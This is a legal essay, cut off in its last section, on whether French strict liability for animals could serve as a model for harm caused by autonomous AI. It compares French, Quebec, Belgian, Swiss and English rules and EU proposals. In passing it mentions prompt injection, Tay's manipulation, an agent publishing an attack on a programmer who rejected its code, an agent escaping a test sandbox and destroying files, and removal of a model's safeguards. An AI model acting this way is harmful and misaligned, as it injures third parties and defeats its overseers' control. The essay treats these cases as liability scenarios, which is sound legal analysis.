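# French liability for animals as a model for harm caused by autonomous AI

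## When must the owner or keeper of an animal pay under French law?

French law makes people pay for the harm their animals do, even when they have done nothing wrong. The rule is in Article 1243 of the Civil Code, which has governed most private law in France since 1804. Liability is strict, meaning that the victim does not have to prove fault and proof of care is no defence. A farmer whose bull gets through a sound fence owes compensation just as a careless farmer does. Some lawyers now propose the rule as a model for harm caused by artificial intelligence systems that act on their own, though it developed through cases about mules, dogs and horses.

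Article 1243 provides, in translation, that the owner of an animal, or whoever is using it, while using it, is liable for the harm it causes, whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped. The wording dates from 1804, as the original edition reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) shows. The rule was Article 1385 until 1 October 2016, when a reform of contract law, the *Ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016*, came into force and renumbered the articles on liability. Légifrance's *Code civil*, the official online text, now lists animals at 1243 and collapsing buildings at 1244. Judgments about older accidents often keep the old numbers.

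### From presumed fault to strict liability

The Code of 1804 had special articles for only two sorts of harmful thing, animals and buildings. A course from the Université d'Orléans, *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, attributes this choice to the danger that buildings pose when their owners neglect them and that animals pose because they are autonomous, meaning that they move by themselves.

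For a long time it was unclear whether an owner could escape liability by proving that he had taken care. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, settled the question in *Montagnier v. Leydon* on 27 October 1885. Leydon's mule had knocked flints off the top of a wall, and the falling flints had harmed Montagnier. The appeal court cleared Leydon because he had been neither negligent nor imprudent. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision. It held that liability for animals rests on a presumption of fault, which the owner can rebut only by proving a chance event or a fault of the victim. Because proof of care was not enough to clear the owner, liability was from then on strict in effect, although the court described it as based on presumed fault.

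The 1885 judgment is probably the "Embrun mule" case, which the jurist Philippe Delebecque cites without a date in *La responsabilité du fait des bâtiments ou du fait des animaux* as the early authority for suing an animal's owner. The judgment names no town, so the identification is not certain.

Industrial accidents then led the courts to extend liability to things in general. Workers hurt by industrial equipment could seldom prove that their employer was at fault, and the Code had no article on boilers. In its *Teffaine* judgment of 16 June 1896, about a boiler explosion that killed a mechanic, the Cour de cassation relied on a phrase in what is now the first paragraph of Article 1242, under which a person answers for harm done by the things in his custody. The court treated this phrase as a rule in its own right, although jurists had read it as merely introducing the articles that follow.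 In *Jand'heur*, on 13 February 1930, its joint chambers confirmed that the keeper of a thing escapes liability only by showing that an external cause, not attributable to him, made the harm impossible to avoid. Parliament has passed separate statutes for work accidents, road accidents and defective products, and this general rule for things covers much of what remains.

The animal rule is therefore older than the general rule on things, though French lawyers now tend to explain it as an application of that rule. Delebecque calls Article 1243 merely a transposition of the general rule to animals, and in his companion course, *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, he sees no technical difference between them. The draft reform of civil liability, which Parliament has not passed, would merge the two in a single article on tangible things in a person's custody. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition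 de loi visant à adapter le droit de la responsabilité civile* (2024) contains only one article, on disturbances between neighbours, despite its broad title. A Sénat bill of the 2025–26 session still cites Article 1243 as the law in force.

### Harm, and the animal's part in it

The rule applies only if the animal has a keeper. The species does not matter. Courts have applied the rule to pigeons and peacocks, and Delebecque notes that it covers wild animals as well as domestic ones if someone has custody of them. It does not cover free-roaming game, which belongs to nobody. The keeper may be a company, as the Cour de cassation accepted in 1984 for a business's dog.

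The victim must then show harm and that the animal played an active part in causing it. The harm can be an injury from a bite or kick, nervous shock from fright, or an infection. If the animal was moving and touched the victim, the court presumes that it played an active part. If there was no contact, the victim must prove that the animal's position or behaviour was abnormal.

The Cour de cassation's judgment of 17 January 2019 shows how little that can require. Two experienced riders had turned into a dead-end lane at a walk and gone about twenty metres when two large dogs, which had been playing on a bank above the lane, ran towards them. The dogs were off the lead, came no closer than ten metres and showed no aggression, but the leading horse bolted. The second rider fell too, though nobody saw her fall and she had no memory of it. The court of appeal in Lyon inferred that her horse had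 bolted either at the dogs or at the panic of the horse in front, and reasoned that the dogs had caused the accident either way.

The dogs' owners objected that their animals had done nothing unusual. The Lyon court had agreed, but held that this did not matter because Article 1243 requires only that the animal play an active part, not that it behave abnormally. The Cour de cassation upheld the result on narrower grounds. It set aside that part of the reasoning as unnecessary and found that the sudden run of two big unleashed dogs, from a bank the riders could not see, was itself abnormal behaviour.

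Service-Public.fr, the French government's information site, summed up the case as if the dogs had behaved normally and their active part were enough for liability. That is closer to the Lyon court's reasoning than to the ground for the Cour de cassation's decision. On the narrower reading, the behaviour must still be abnormal, but this requirement is weak because a victim need not show that the animal acted out of character. Dogs normally play and run, but the setting made that behaviour abnormal here, since there were horses below and no warning.

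The two owners had to pay the rider about €821,000 between them, plus €3,000 to each of her parents. They were liable *in solidum*, so she could claim the whole sum from either. Delebecque explains that when several people are liable for the same accident, they split the liability among themselves in proportion to fault, or equally if nobody proves any fault.

### Who has custody

Custody (*garde*) consists of three powers over a thing or an animal: use, direction and control. The Orléans course describes direction as the power to decide what a thing is used for, and control as the power to say how it is used. The keeper (*gardien*) is whoever has custody when the harm occurs. This definition of custody comes from the joint chambers' *Franck* judgment of 2 December 1941, in which the victim of a road accident involving a stolen car sued the car's owner. The court held that the owner, deprived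 of all three powers over the car, no longer had custody of it and that the thief did.

Article 1243 fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because its text holds the owner liable whether or not the animal was in custody. According to the same course, judges had to ignore those words without comment to make custody the test in every case. The text and the custody test are compatible in practice because courts presume that the owner is the keeper unless the owner proves that somebody else had taken over. If a dog slips its lead, nobody else has become its keeper, so its owner still pays. One of the dogs in the 2019 case had joined a passing neighbour and her dog on their walk, and the Lyon court held that it remained in the custody of its absent owner.

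Custody passes when an owner hands the animal over for long enough, and fully enough, for the other person to be in charge of it. On 13 February 1998 the Versailles court of appeal ruled on a case in which a dog had bitten a five-year-old child. The owner had left the dog for a few days with a woman who had agreed to take custody of it, and the court held her liable instead of the owner. Delebecque also treats a vet as the keeper during treatment and a farrier as the keeper during shoeing. A friend or an employee who only takes the animal for a walk does not become its keeper.

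The harder cases involve riders. On 21 May 2015 the Cour de cassation considered the case of a woman who did not usually ride but got on a pony after her niece had ridden it without trouble. The pony galloped off and reared, she fell, and it fell on her. If custody had passed to her, she would have had no claim under the animal rule, because a keeper cannot invoke it against the owner for her own injuries. The court held that custody had not passed, because she had been in the saddle for only a moment and plainly had no control.

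In *Deuxième chambre civile — 16 juillet 2020* (2020), a man was riding his own horse as part of the escort in an *abrivado*, a festival event in southern France in which riders lead bulls through a town. The horse bolted and badly injured a spectator. The question was whether custody of the horse had passed from the rider to the *manadier*, the bull breeder in charge of the event. The court of appeal in Nîmes held that it had, because the *manadier* set the route, chose the horses and riders, and assigned each a place. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision. A power to give instructions does not by itself transfer custody, at least where the person giving them is not the rider's employer, and a man riding his own horse keeps at least its use and control.

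The courts treat whoever has actual control of the animal as its keeper, and this is not necessarily the rider or the person giving the orders. Their decisions can be hard to predict. The Orléans course suggests that they may really depend on who profits from the activity. An employer remains keeper of a ladder he gives an employee to pick fruit with, but a neighbour who borrows the same ladder to mend his own roof becomes its keeper, even though the employee and the neighbour handle it in the same way.

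Delebecque qualifies his view that the animal rule only applies the general rule to animals. He writes that custody of an animal cannot be wholly identified with custody of a thing, because an animal has a certain autonomy. He does not develop the point, and the courts look for the same three powers over a horse as over a car. A 1999 case about a supermarket trolley may explain his reservation. The Cour de cassation held that a customer who takes a trolley becomes its keeper, and stressed that the trolley was inert and had no dynamism of its own. Unlike a customer holding a trolley, a person on a pony's back may not control it, as the 2015 case shows.

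### What frees the keeper

Since care is no defence, the keeper must point to a cause outside himself and the animal. Such a cause, whether an event or another person's conduct, frees him completely if it was both unforeseeable and irresistible. If a third party's conduct was not both, the keeper still owes the victim full compensation and can only try to recover some of it from the third party.

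The victim's fault frees the keeper entirely if it was unforeseeable and irresistible, and otherwise it can reduce what he owes. From 1982 until April 1987, the Cour de cassation refused such reductions, so a fault that did not free the keeper entirely had no effect on his liability. The court applied its new approach on 1 July 1987 in a case about a chained dog, reprinted as an exercise in Masaryk University's *Analyse de décision de justice*. It quashed the lower court's decision because the judges had not asked whether the victim's fault had contributed to the harm, which would have meant shared liability.

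An owner or keeper cannot easily escape liability entirely. In *Cass. Civ. 27 mars 2014 n° 13-15.528* (2014), a dog bit a woman who had deliberately entered a private courtyard although the gate was closed and she had been warned of the danger. The appeal court rejected her whole claim because it considered her conduct unforeseeable and irresistible, but the Cour de cassation quashed that ruling.

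Delebecque also lists acceptance of risk, the idea that somebody who knowingly takes part in a dangerous activity cannot complain of its normal dangers. He cites a 1999 judgment against a rider who knew that bulls roamed free on the ranch where he rode, and who fell when one of them frightened his horse. That judgment now looks doubtful as authority, because the Cour de cassation reversed the earlier case law on liability for things on 4 November 2010. The law professor Patrice Jourdain recorded the change in *L'acceptation des risques n'écarte plus la responsabilité du gardien d'une chose* (2011). On 21 May 2015, the same day as the pony ruling, the same chamber repeated in *Chambre civile 2, 21 mai 2015, 14-14.812* (2015) that the keeper of a thing cannot use the victim's acceptance of risk as a defence.

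Both judgments concern the general rule for things, but if the animal rule merely applies that rule to animals, the defence should no longer be available for animals either. Members of parliament think it is gone. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the courts' abandonment of the defence leaves bull breeders liable under Article 1243 without any negligence and threatens many local festivals. A later bill there describes the breeder as liable even when a spectator deliberately climbs the barriers to confront the bull. That is somewhat overstated, since the spectator's fault can still reduce the award.

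Parliament has made an exception for sport by limiting participants' liability to each other for harm done by things in their custody. An earlier Sénat bill proposed freeing any keeper who was not at fault from liability if the victim had accepted the risk. A member of the Assemblée nationale recently asked the government to exempt events with animals from Articles 1242 and 1243.

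## Who has compared autonomous AI with animals, and what would an animal rule change?

The case for treating autonomous AI like animals starts from four features they share. Both act by themselves, are not fully predictable, have no money and cannot be sued. When an animal injures someone, the law makes its owner or keeper pay compensation, and the same solution might work for AI.

The argument appeals to lawyers because fault is hard to prove when a machine has learned its behaviour. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces this concern to Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm that a manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. If the user could not foresee it either, a victim who has to prove fault may have no claim against anybody. Under the French animal rule, the owner of a horse that bolts is liable even if it has never bolted before.

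### A human always answers

Desmoulin-Canselier (2012), in *Les intelligences non humaines et le droit*, asked whether French law has a place for non-human intelligence, whether in animals or machines. She found that intelligence makes no difference to liability. An owner or keeper pays for harm done by a clever animal on the same terms as for harm done by a stupid one. Even the courts that once put animals on trial did not single out intelligent species, and they often tried insects and pigs.

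She reached the same conclusion about machines. Depending on the case, the victim sues the designer, the distributor, the owner or the user, and the machine's autonomy does not reduce the liability of its user or owner. One of her examples is Kelkoo, which had to meet its legal duties even though it used software agents to compare prices online. The Versailles court of appeal held in 2009 that the company had not given consumers the information it owed them, and the Cour de cassation upheld part of that judgment in 2011.

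Desmoulin-Canselier compares animal and artificial intelligence but does not propose an animal rule for AI. Liability for animals is strict, whereas much of what she writes about machines concerns fault. She expects victims to look for fault among the designer, the developer, the expert whose knowledge went into the system, the specialist who encoded it, and the user. The victim always has a human to sue, but may have to work out which of these people made the mistake.

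Some writers would make the animal or the machine itself a legal person. Desmoulin-Canselier cites Gunther Teubner, who argued in 2006 that there is no decisive objection to legal personality for animals and electronic agents. She is not persuaded, at least for animals, partly because a legal person must be able to bear duties as well as hold rights.

Animals also came up briefly in the European Union's debate on robots. The draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), by the rapporteur Mady Delvaux, asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a category of their own. The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), kept the question about categories but dropped the list. It also added "absence of life in the biological sense" to the features that define a smart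 robot.

Parliament also became more cautious about strict liability. The draft had included, as a possible starting point, strict liability for whoever was best placed to insure. In the resolution, Parliament left that out and asked the European Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would put liability on the person able to minimise the risk. Parliament stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, but it kept a status of "electronic person" among the options to study for the long run. The draft's reference to animals is therefore weak evidence of support for an animal rule, because it was one item in an open question and Parliament removed it within nine months.

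### Replacing "animal" with "algorithm"

In *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, Nicolas Vermeys (2018), who teaches law in Montreal, went further and tried out the wording of an actual rule. He started from Article 1465 of the Civil Code of Québec, which makes the keeper of a thing liable for harm caused by the thing's "autonomous act" unless the keeper proves that he was not at fault.

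Quebec lawyers have taken the phrase to mean that the thing moves by itself, which easily covers a driverless car that hits a pedestrian but not a chatbot that defames somebody. Vermeys thinks courts could avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the thing played an active part in the harm. He is more concerned about the keeper's defence, because nobody expects a reasonably careful person to understand how an artificial neural network works, so a user could show fairly easily that he was not at fault.

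Suing the manufacturer can be difficult too. In Quebec, a manufacturer is not liable for a safety defect that nobody could have known about when it made or supplied the product. Deep learning is so new that this defence could often succeed. It may also be hard to say what counts as a defect. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day hostile users had taught it to post racist messages. The algorithm had worked as designed. Vermeys would still call it a safety defect that outsiders could influence Tay so directly, but he accepts that others would disagree.

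Vermeys therefore turned to the next article of the Code, Article 1466, which makes the owner of an animal liable for the harm it causes, whether it was in his custody or somebody else's, or had strayed or escaped. Anyone using the animal is liable together with the owner during that time. Vermeys proposed replacing the word "animal" with "algorithm". This would create strict liability, which several writers on AI had already called for. The rule would also be more certain than the rule on things, because it depends on ownership instead of custody. Because he chose the algorithm rather than the device it runs in, the company that owns the software would usually be liable.

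Quebec's Article 1466 is better for victims than the French article. In France either the owner or the user is liable, but not both, so the child in the 1998 Versailles case could recover only from the woman who was looking after the dog. Under the Quebec article, the child could also have claimed from the owner. A similar rule for AI would help a victim who does not know how the developer and the user divided control of the system.

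Vermeys also considers a much more uncomfortable precedent, the law of slavery in the United States, where some states made owners liable for wrongs their slaves committed. He makes his repugnance for slavery clear and relies only on the argument about compensation. Slaves could not compensate victims, and neither can an AI system, so a victim can recover only from a person with assets. This leads him to the same rule as the comparison with animals.

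Vermeys has reservations about his own proposal. AI systems do not feel as animals do, and the biological likeness is poor. Open-source code, which anybody may copy and change, may have no obvious owner to sue. He also distrusts laws written in a hurry for new technology. For example, a District of Columbia law on autonomous cars required a person in the control seat who was ready to take over. Read literally, it would ban cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

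He also doubts whether the comparison will last, citing a remark by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, reported in 2015, that a computer's capacity to learn was roughly that of a frog. AI systems have since far surpassed that level. This weakens the comparison as a description of AI, but it weakens the legal argument less, because liability for animals has never depended on their intelligence, and French courts apply the same rule to pigeons and horses.

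Vermeys is less consistent about how much his substitution would achieve. He writes that the existing rule on things would probably lead to a similar result, but he argued earlier that users could easily escape liability under it by disproving fault. If the earlier argument is right, the two rules give opposite results when a careful user's system does something nobody expected, which is the kind of case people want a new rule for.

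### What would change in each country

The effect of an animal rule depends on how strict a country's rule on animals is and which existing rule it would replace. The table compares five legal systems, leaving aside product liability and special statutes such as those on road accidents.

| Legal system | Harm done by an animal | Harm done by another thing | Effect of treating AI like an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
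| France | Strict liability, unless there is an external cause | The same | Small |
| Quebec | Strict liability of the owner, and of the user with him | The keeper escapes by proving that he was not at fault | Careful owners and users would have to pay |
| Switzerland | The keeper escapes by proving due care | The victim must usually prove fault | The keeper, not the victim, would have to prove how careful he was |
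| Belgium (since 2025) | Strict liability, even after an unforeseeable event | Strict liability if the thing was defective | The victim would not have to prove a defect |
| England | Strict liability for dangerous species; for others, it depends on what the keeper knew | The victim must usually prove negligence | Depends on how the law classed the system |

In France an animal rule would change little, because the general rule for things is already strict. An unexpected decision by an AI system would presumably not count as an external cause, so it would not free the keeper from liability. Software seldom touches anybody, so under either rule the victim would usually have to prove that it behaved abnormally. The 2019 case of the two running dogs suggests that this need not be difficult.

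An animal rule could still make a difference in France for AI that exists only as software. Article 1242 does not specify whether the "things" it covers must have a physical form, and the draft reform of civil liability would limit the rule to tangible things. A special article on AI could expressly cover software, although Parliament could do the same by adding a few words to the general rule.

French courts apply the custody test to animals despite the wording of Article 1243 on escaped animals. If a rule for AI copied that wording, courts would probably apply the same test, so the wording alone would not make an owner liable for a system that nobody controlled any longer. The parties would still dispute who had custody, as they would under the general rule.

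An animal rule would change the law much more in Quebec. A company that chose a reputable AI system, followed the instructions and supervised the system's work would have a good defence under the rule on things. Under Vermeys's version of Article 1466, it would lose that defence and be liable as a user alongside the owner of the algorithm.

A rule on animals need not be strict. Under Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, the keeper of an animal is liable unless he proves that he took all the care the circumstances required in keeping and supervising it, or that the harm would have happened anyway. A similar rule for AI would spare victims from proving fault, which helps when the evidence is inside a system they cannot examine. But it would also have the weakness that Vermeys found in Quebec's rule on things. If little can be expected of an ordinary user of a neural network, he can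 easily prove due care, and the victim of an unforeseeable act gets nothing from him.

Belgium has moved in the other direction. Its old article on animals had the same wording as the French one, but Joisten (2025), in *Cour de cassation, 25 octobre 2024*, explains that Belgian courts presumed both that the keeper was at fault and that his fault had caused the harm. The keeper could rebut only the second presumption, and to do so he had to point to an outside cause and show that the animal had not behaved abnormally or unforeseeably.

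The 2024 judgment concerned a six-year-old boy who entered a meadow fenced with barbed wire and walked up to a foal to stroke it. The foal's mother kicked him, injuring him badly. The court of appeal in Antwerp divided liability equally between the boy's parents, who had not supervised him, and the mare's keepers. It considered that a keeper could never escape liability entirely. Belgium's Cour de cassation quashed the decision. It held that a keeper could escape liability if the animal had behaved predictably and the victim's own wrongful act had caused the harm, even if the victim was too young to be at fault.

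The old Belgian rule would have been useful for AI in one respect, because it counted unpredictable behaviour against the keeper, who could not have pleaded that nobody foresaw what the system did. But the keeper could escape liability when an outsider had provoked the harm, as in an earlier case in which somebody threw firecrackers under a horse's feet.

Book 6 of the new Belgian Civil Code removed that defence on 1 January 2025. Under Article 6.17 the keeper is liable without fault, even if the harm resulted from an unforeseeable event or the conduct of a third party. The keeper can be liable even when the animal does nothing. The preparatory documents give the example of an animal that falls asleep on a cycle path and causes a crash. A person who hits a horse and gets kicked cannot rely on the article, and other faults by the victim can reduce the award, but a child under twelve recovers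 in full. Joisten concludes that the boy in the meadow would now receive full compensation, and that the mare's keepers could then claim a contribution from his parents.

The treatment of third parties would matter a good deal for AI, because outsiders can manipulate a system through what it reads, as Tay's users did, or by hiding instructions in a web page or message (prompt injection). Under a rule like Belgium's new Article 6.17, the keeper would pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the outsider. He would bear the loss if the outsider had no money or could not be found. This protects victims of such manipulation better than the French rule, under which the keeper would owe nothing if the interference had been both unforeseeable and irresistible.

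England has a more complicated rule. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable even if he did not know that the particular animal was dangerous. For other species, such as dogs and horses, he is strictly liable only if he knew of the characteristic that made the harm likely, or likely to be severe. That characteristic must be unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

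Krook suggests adapting the Act to AI agents, in a paper mainly about crimes that agents might commit by hiring people online. The user would be the keeper. An agent might count as a "dangerous species" if it had known criminal tendencies, lacked safeguards, or was an open-source model that had not gone through adversarial testing. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the resulting harm.

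Krook acknowledges that if an agent has never behaved dangerously before, the user may not know that it can, and would then not be liable. He also describes an agent that wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. If the agent had not behaved dangerously before, the programmer might have had no claim against the user. Sporadic misbehaviour of this kind makes autonomous AI hard to deal with under fault-based rules, and in such cases the comparison with animals would not solve the problem.

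The gap arises partly from how Krook summarises the Act. He says it requires knowledge of the danger even for a dangerous species, but it requires this only for other species. If Parliament declared a class of AI agents dangerous in advance, their users would have to pay for the first harm as well as later ones.

Knowledge may also be easier to prove than he assumes. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses that had panicked and escaped from their field caused a road accident. The House of Lords held their keepers liable, although horses normally behave that way when badly frightened. The keepers needed only to know this about horses in general. By the same reasoning, a user who knew that AI agents tend to go wrong in certain situations could be liable the first time his own agent did so.

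## Who would count as the keeper of an AI system?

French law holds an animal's keeper liable for the harm it causes. Applying that rule to AI helps a victim only if it identifies a keeper who can pay. A dog usually has one keeper, but with an AI system, several companies may share the powers of use, direction and control that make someone a keeper.

Suppose a shop rents a delivery robot from a leasing company. A courier firm runs the robot for the shop, and the robot's developer updates its software remotely. The robot swerves to avoid a rubbish bin and knocks down a pedestrian. Nobody told it to swerve, and none of the four companies was careless.

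If the robot were a dog, a French court could easily identify its keeper. The court would presume that the leasing company was the keeper because it owned the dog, and the company would reply that it had handed the dog over for months. The shop told the courier firm where to send the dog, but the power to give instructions does not by itself transfer custody, as the 2020 bull breeder case showed. The courier firm kept the dog, took it out and could hold it back, so the firm would be liable as keeper. The dog's breeder and trainer would not be liable, because they lost all power over the dog when they gave it up.

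The courier firm has the use of the robot in the same way. It also has most of the direction, since it decides when the robot goes out and which streets it takes. But it has less control, because it can stop the robot but cannot find out why the robot swerved or correct the fault. Only the developer can do that, and an overnight update can change how the robot moves without anybody at the firm noticing.

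A court might instead apply the 1985 statute on road accidents, if it accepted that the robot was a motor vehicle, but it would face the same question of who the keeper is. In the doctoral thesis *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile*, Vial (2022) points out that the statute refers to the driver or keeper of the vehicle. An autonomous vehicle may have no driver and nobody in effective control.

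### The argument that nobody has custody

Vermeys starts from a definition by the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, under which the keeper of a thing must be able to supervise and master all its elements, perhaps including its "internal secrets", and not merely handle it, because he could not otherwise prevent the harm. The user of an AI system can seldom do this, because the code is often a trade secret. Vermeys considers the programmer no better placed, because a system that keeps learning goes beyond its original programming and makes decisions the programmer can neither foresee nor control.

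Two Belgian lawyers, Jacquemin and Hubin, also fear that if AI outstrips human abilities, no human will have the power of direction that courts expect of a keeper (quoted in George, *L'adaptation des régimes existants*, 2022). In a master's thesis from Liège, *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques* (2026), Meunier adds that some systems can change their behaviour after release without human intervention.

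This argument is hard to reconcile with Article 1243, which makes the owner of a runaway dog liable even though he can neither direct nor control it. As Vial explains, an escape does not transfer custody. The owner therefore keeps custody despite losing control, unless someone else has taken over the dog. By the same reasoning, a robot that merely behaves unpredictably should still have a keeper.

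Courts have also not required keepers to understand what they keep. Vial cites French judgments that treated as keepers people who could not understand their own actions, and an organisation that had no real control over the thing. According to George, a keeper in Belgium cannot plead that he could not have known about a defect, or that he knew little about the technology.

The French cases on transfer suggest that an animal still has a keeper when the person using it lacks control. In the 2015 pony case, lack of control only stopped custody from passing to the rider. By the same reasoning, if the courier firm never had enough control over the robot, custody would stay with the leasing company. That would be odd, because the leasing company has less influence over the robot's behaviour than the firm or the developer.

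### Powers divided among several people

The comparison with animals is less helpful here because an AI system, unlike an animal, can be reprogrammed remotely while someone else is using it. Meunier describes a similar division of powers for AI systems in general. The developer chooses the design and the training data. The business that deploys the system feeds it more data and sometimes trains it further, and users influence the results through their requests. Each has some power over the system, but nobody has all three powers that make up custody.

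Presuming that the owner is the keeper would formally settle the question. The drafters of the Belgian reform defended this presumption by arguing that owners know what they own and can easily insure it. George thinks it would be unfair for AI, since the owner of a self-driving car might have to pay because neither the software company nor the manufacturer owned the car. The presumption also suits cloud computing badly, since the machine and the service that runs on it may belong to different companies. She would prefer the keeper to be whoever can supervise, control and access the data and algorithms, which in the car example would probably be the developer.

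French courts have divided custody in their own way since the liquid oxygen case of 5 January 1956. A cylinder of compressed oxygen had exploded during delivery and injured people. The Cour de cassation held that an owner who entrusts a thing to someone else remains liable unless that person also receives every means of preventing the harm. It said the lower court should have asked whether the holder of the cylinder could supervise and control all its elements.

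The jurist Berthold Goldman's theory separates custody of a thing's structure from custody of its behaviour. If a cylinder bursts because of something inside it, the manufacturer pays as keeper of the structure. If a carrier injures someone by dropping the cylinder, the carrier pays as keeper of its behaviour.

Courts have mostly used the distinction for things with a "dynamism of their own", a phrase that fits robots well. Vial suggests that the manufacturer of an AI system might have custody of its structure and the user custody of its behaviour. But he reports that courts applied the distinction unevenly and gradually abandoned it. Special rules on road accidents and defective products came to govern many of the cases where it had been useful. The distinction also brought fault back into a form of liability that is supposed not to depend on fault, because to identify the keeper of the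 structure, a court had to ask who could have detected the defect and prevented the danger. That is close to asking who had been negligent.

The distinction between structure and behaviour is harder to apply to software. The robot's swerve was behaviour in the ordinary sense, but it resulted from the way the developer had built the robot. Meunier thinks it is impossible in practice to tell how much of a wrong output comes from the original model and how much from the data it processed in use. That may be true if the courier firm has trained the robot further on its own routes, but it seems too pessimistic if only the developer can change the software, because a court could then treat the swerve as a matter of structure and hold the developer liable.

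Meunier also considers joint custody, under which the developer and the business using the system would each owe the victim full compensation. His precedent is a 2010 Belgian judgment about the shared parts of a block of flats. The keeper there was the association of co-owners, which is a single legal person, so the judgment only weakly supports holding several independent companies liable together.

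### Naming the person in advance

Other proposals avoid the custody test and specify who must pay. Under Vermeys's version of the Quebec rule on animals, the owner of the algorithm would pay. Buying an Echo speaker does not make someone the owner of Alexa, the assistant that runs on it, so Amazon would pay for harm that Alexa caused. Vermeys considers this consistent with placing liability on the person best able to limit the risk.

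In the example, the pedestrian could claim from both the developer and the courier firm, which is the user. Vermeys mentions only users who misuse their speaker, but the article he borrows also covers careful users. A drawback of his rule is that it may be hard to say who owns an AI system. George advises against relying on ownership for this reason, noting that lawyers disagree about who owns data.

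The Paris lawyer Bensoussan proposed a different order in *Droit des robots*, an interview published in the French law review *Recueil Dalloz* in July 2015. He would hold the supplier of the AI liable first, then the user, because the robot can learn, and then the owner if that was somebody else. The manufacturer would remain liable for safety defects. The pedestrian would therefore claim first against the developer and last against the leasing company, whereas the French presumption starts with the owner.

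Bensoussan called this a cascade but did not explain when liability would pass from one person to the next. The pedestrian would be well protected if the courier firm had to pay whenever the developer was bankrupt or impossible to find, but might have to sue all the companies in turn if each could avoid liability by blaming the next.

The European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies proposed a more flexible test in its November 2019 report. It recommended strict liability for technology that operates in public places and may typically cause significant harm, and it gave delivery robots as a possible example. The operator would be liable, meaning the person who controls the risk of running the system and benefits from running it.

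The group distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on and benefits from the system's use, like the courier firm. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides essential support, like the developer. Strict liability would fall on whichever of them had more control over the risk. The group observed that as systems become more autonomous, updating the algorithms may matter more than switching the machine on. This suggests that the developer would be liable in the example, but the pedestrian would still have to work out which company had more control, or sue both and let the court decide.

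In its resolution of 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law and included a draft that would remove that difficulty. All the operators of a system would be jointly liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from any of them. The operators would then divide it according to how much control each had over the risk. However, a backend operator already covered by product liability would not count as an operator. If that applied to the developer, the pedestrian could sue only the courier firm as an operator and would need to prove a defect to recover from the developer.

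Parliament's draft made liability strict only for listed high-risk systems. The operator of any other system could avoid liability by proving that he was not at fault, but not by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This was a clear change from Parliament's 2016 draft on robotics, which suggested, in a passage Vermeys quotes, that the more autonomous a robot was, the less liable other parties should be, and that the longer its training had lasted, the more liable its trainer should be.

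Vial considered Article 1243 as a model but concluded that it left the main problem unsolved, because somebody would still have to identify the keeper. His own draft law makes liability strict and allocates it according to how much control humans have over the system. If nobody can identify the developer or the supplier, the user pays in full. If either is known, that party may share liability with the user. The developer is liable for a design defect, which exists if the system acted abnormally given its purpose, technical features, training and surroundings.

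Vial would have the CNIL, France's data protection authority, keep a register of AI systems to make developers easier to find. Developers of the more autonomous systems would have to name everyone who worked on the design and submit the complete code before release. The pedestrian could then look up who built the robot. But many companies would resist handing over their code, and a victim would still have to argue about whether a particular action was abnormal.

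Of these proposals, Parliament's draft and Vermeys's rule seem the most useful to the pedestrian, because the courier firm would have to pay even if the developer had more control. The firm could then argue with the developer about how to share the cost. Copying Article 1243 would not achieve this, since it would make only one of them pay.

### Two kinds of escape

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent on computers with no internet connection, and the agent escapes and destroys another company's files. The animal rule handles this case well because the developer had all three powers over the agent before it escaped and nobody has taken them over since. Like the owner of a runaway dog, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been.

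The victim would probably have to prove that the agent had behaved abnormally, but breaking out of a test environment is good evidence of that. The larger obstacle is that the existing rule for things, according to Vial, covers only tangible ones. A special article that covered software would help the victim in such a case, because a manufacturer can escape product liability by proving that it never put the product into circulation.

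The animal rule is much less useful when a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses the altered copy to harm somebody. Unlike the owner of a runaway dog, the developer still has the original, but only the stranger has the use, direction and control of the copy. The stranger is therefore its keeper, as the thief was the keeper of the stolen car in the *Franck* case. The victim may never find the stranger, and cannot hold the developer liable as keeper because the developer does not control the copy.

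A rule based on ownership could make the developer liable if it still owned the rights in the original model, even though it knew nothing of the changes. Vermeys does not go that far. For open-source code, he follows the jurist Nathalie Nevejans, who would in principle hold liable whoever built the application that allowed the robot to cause harm, which here is again the stranger.

Vial's rule would help if an identifiable business had used the altered copy, because the business would have to pay in full if nobody could find the person who altered it. Parliament's 2020 draft would make an operator pay when the person who tampered with its system was untraceable or had no money, but a developer does not operate a stranger's copy. If the stranger used the copy himself and nobody can find him, the victim may have to prove that the developer was at fault in releasing the model, the kind of proof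 an animal rule is meant to make unnecessary.

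## Where does the comparison fail, and what does European law use instead?

Even an AI system with an obvious keeper differs from an animal. A company designed it, it works away from its keeper, it belongs to no species, and it can do kinds of harm that no dog can. Only some of these differences matter much for liability.

### Control and normal behaviour

The Swiss lawyers Métille and Guyot (2015) argue in *Le moment est venu de reconnaître un statut juridique aux robots* that the reason for the animal rule does not apply to robots. In their view, an animal's keeper is liable because the animal is a danger he must constantly control, whereas a robot is meant to move about alone and deal with people without constant supervision. They expect people to leave more and more decisions to robots, whose analysis will often be faster and more accurate than a human's.

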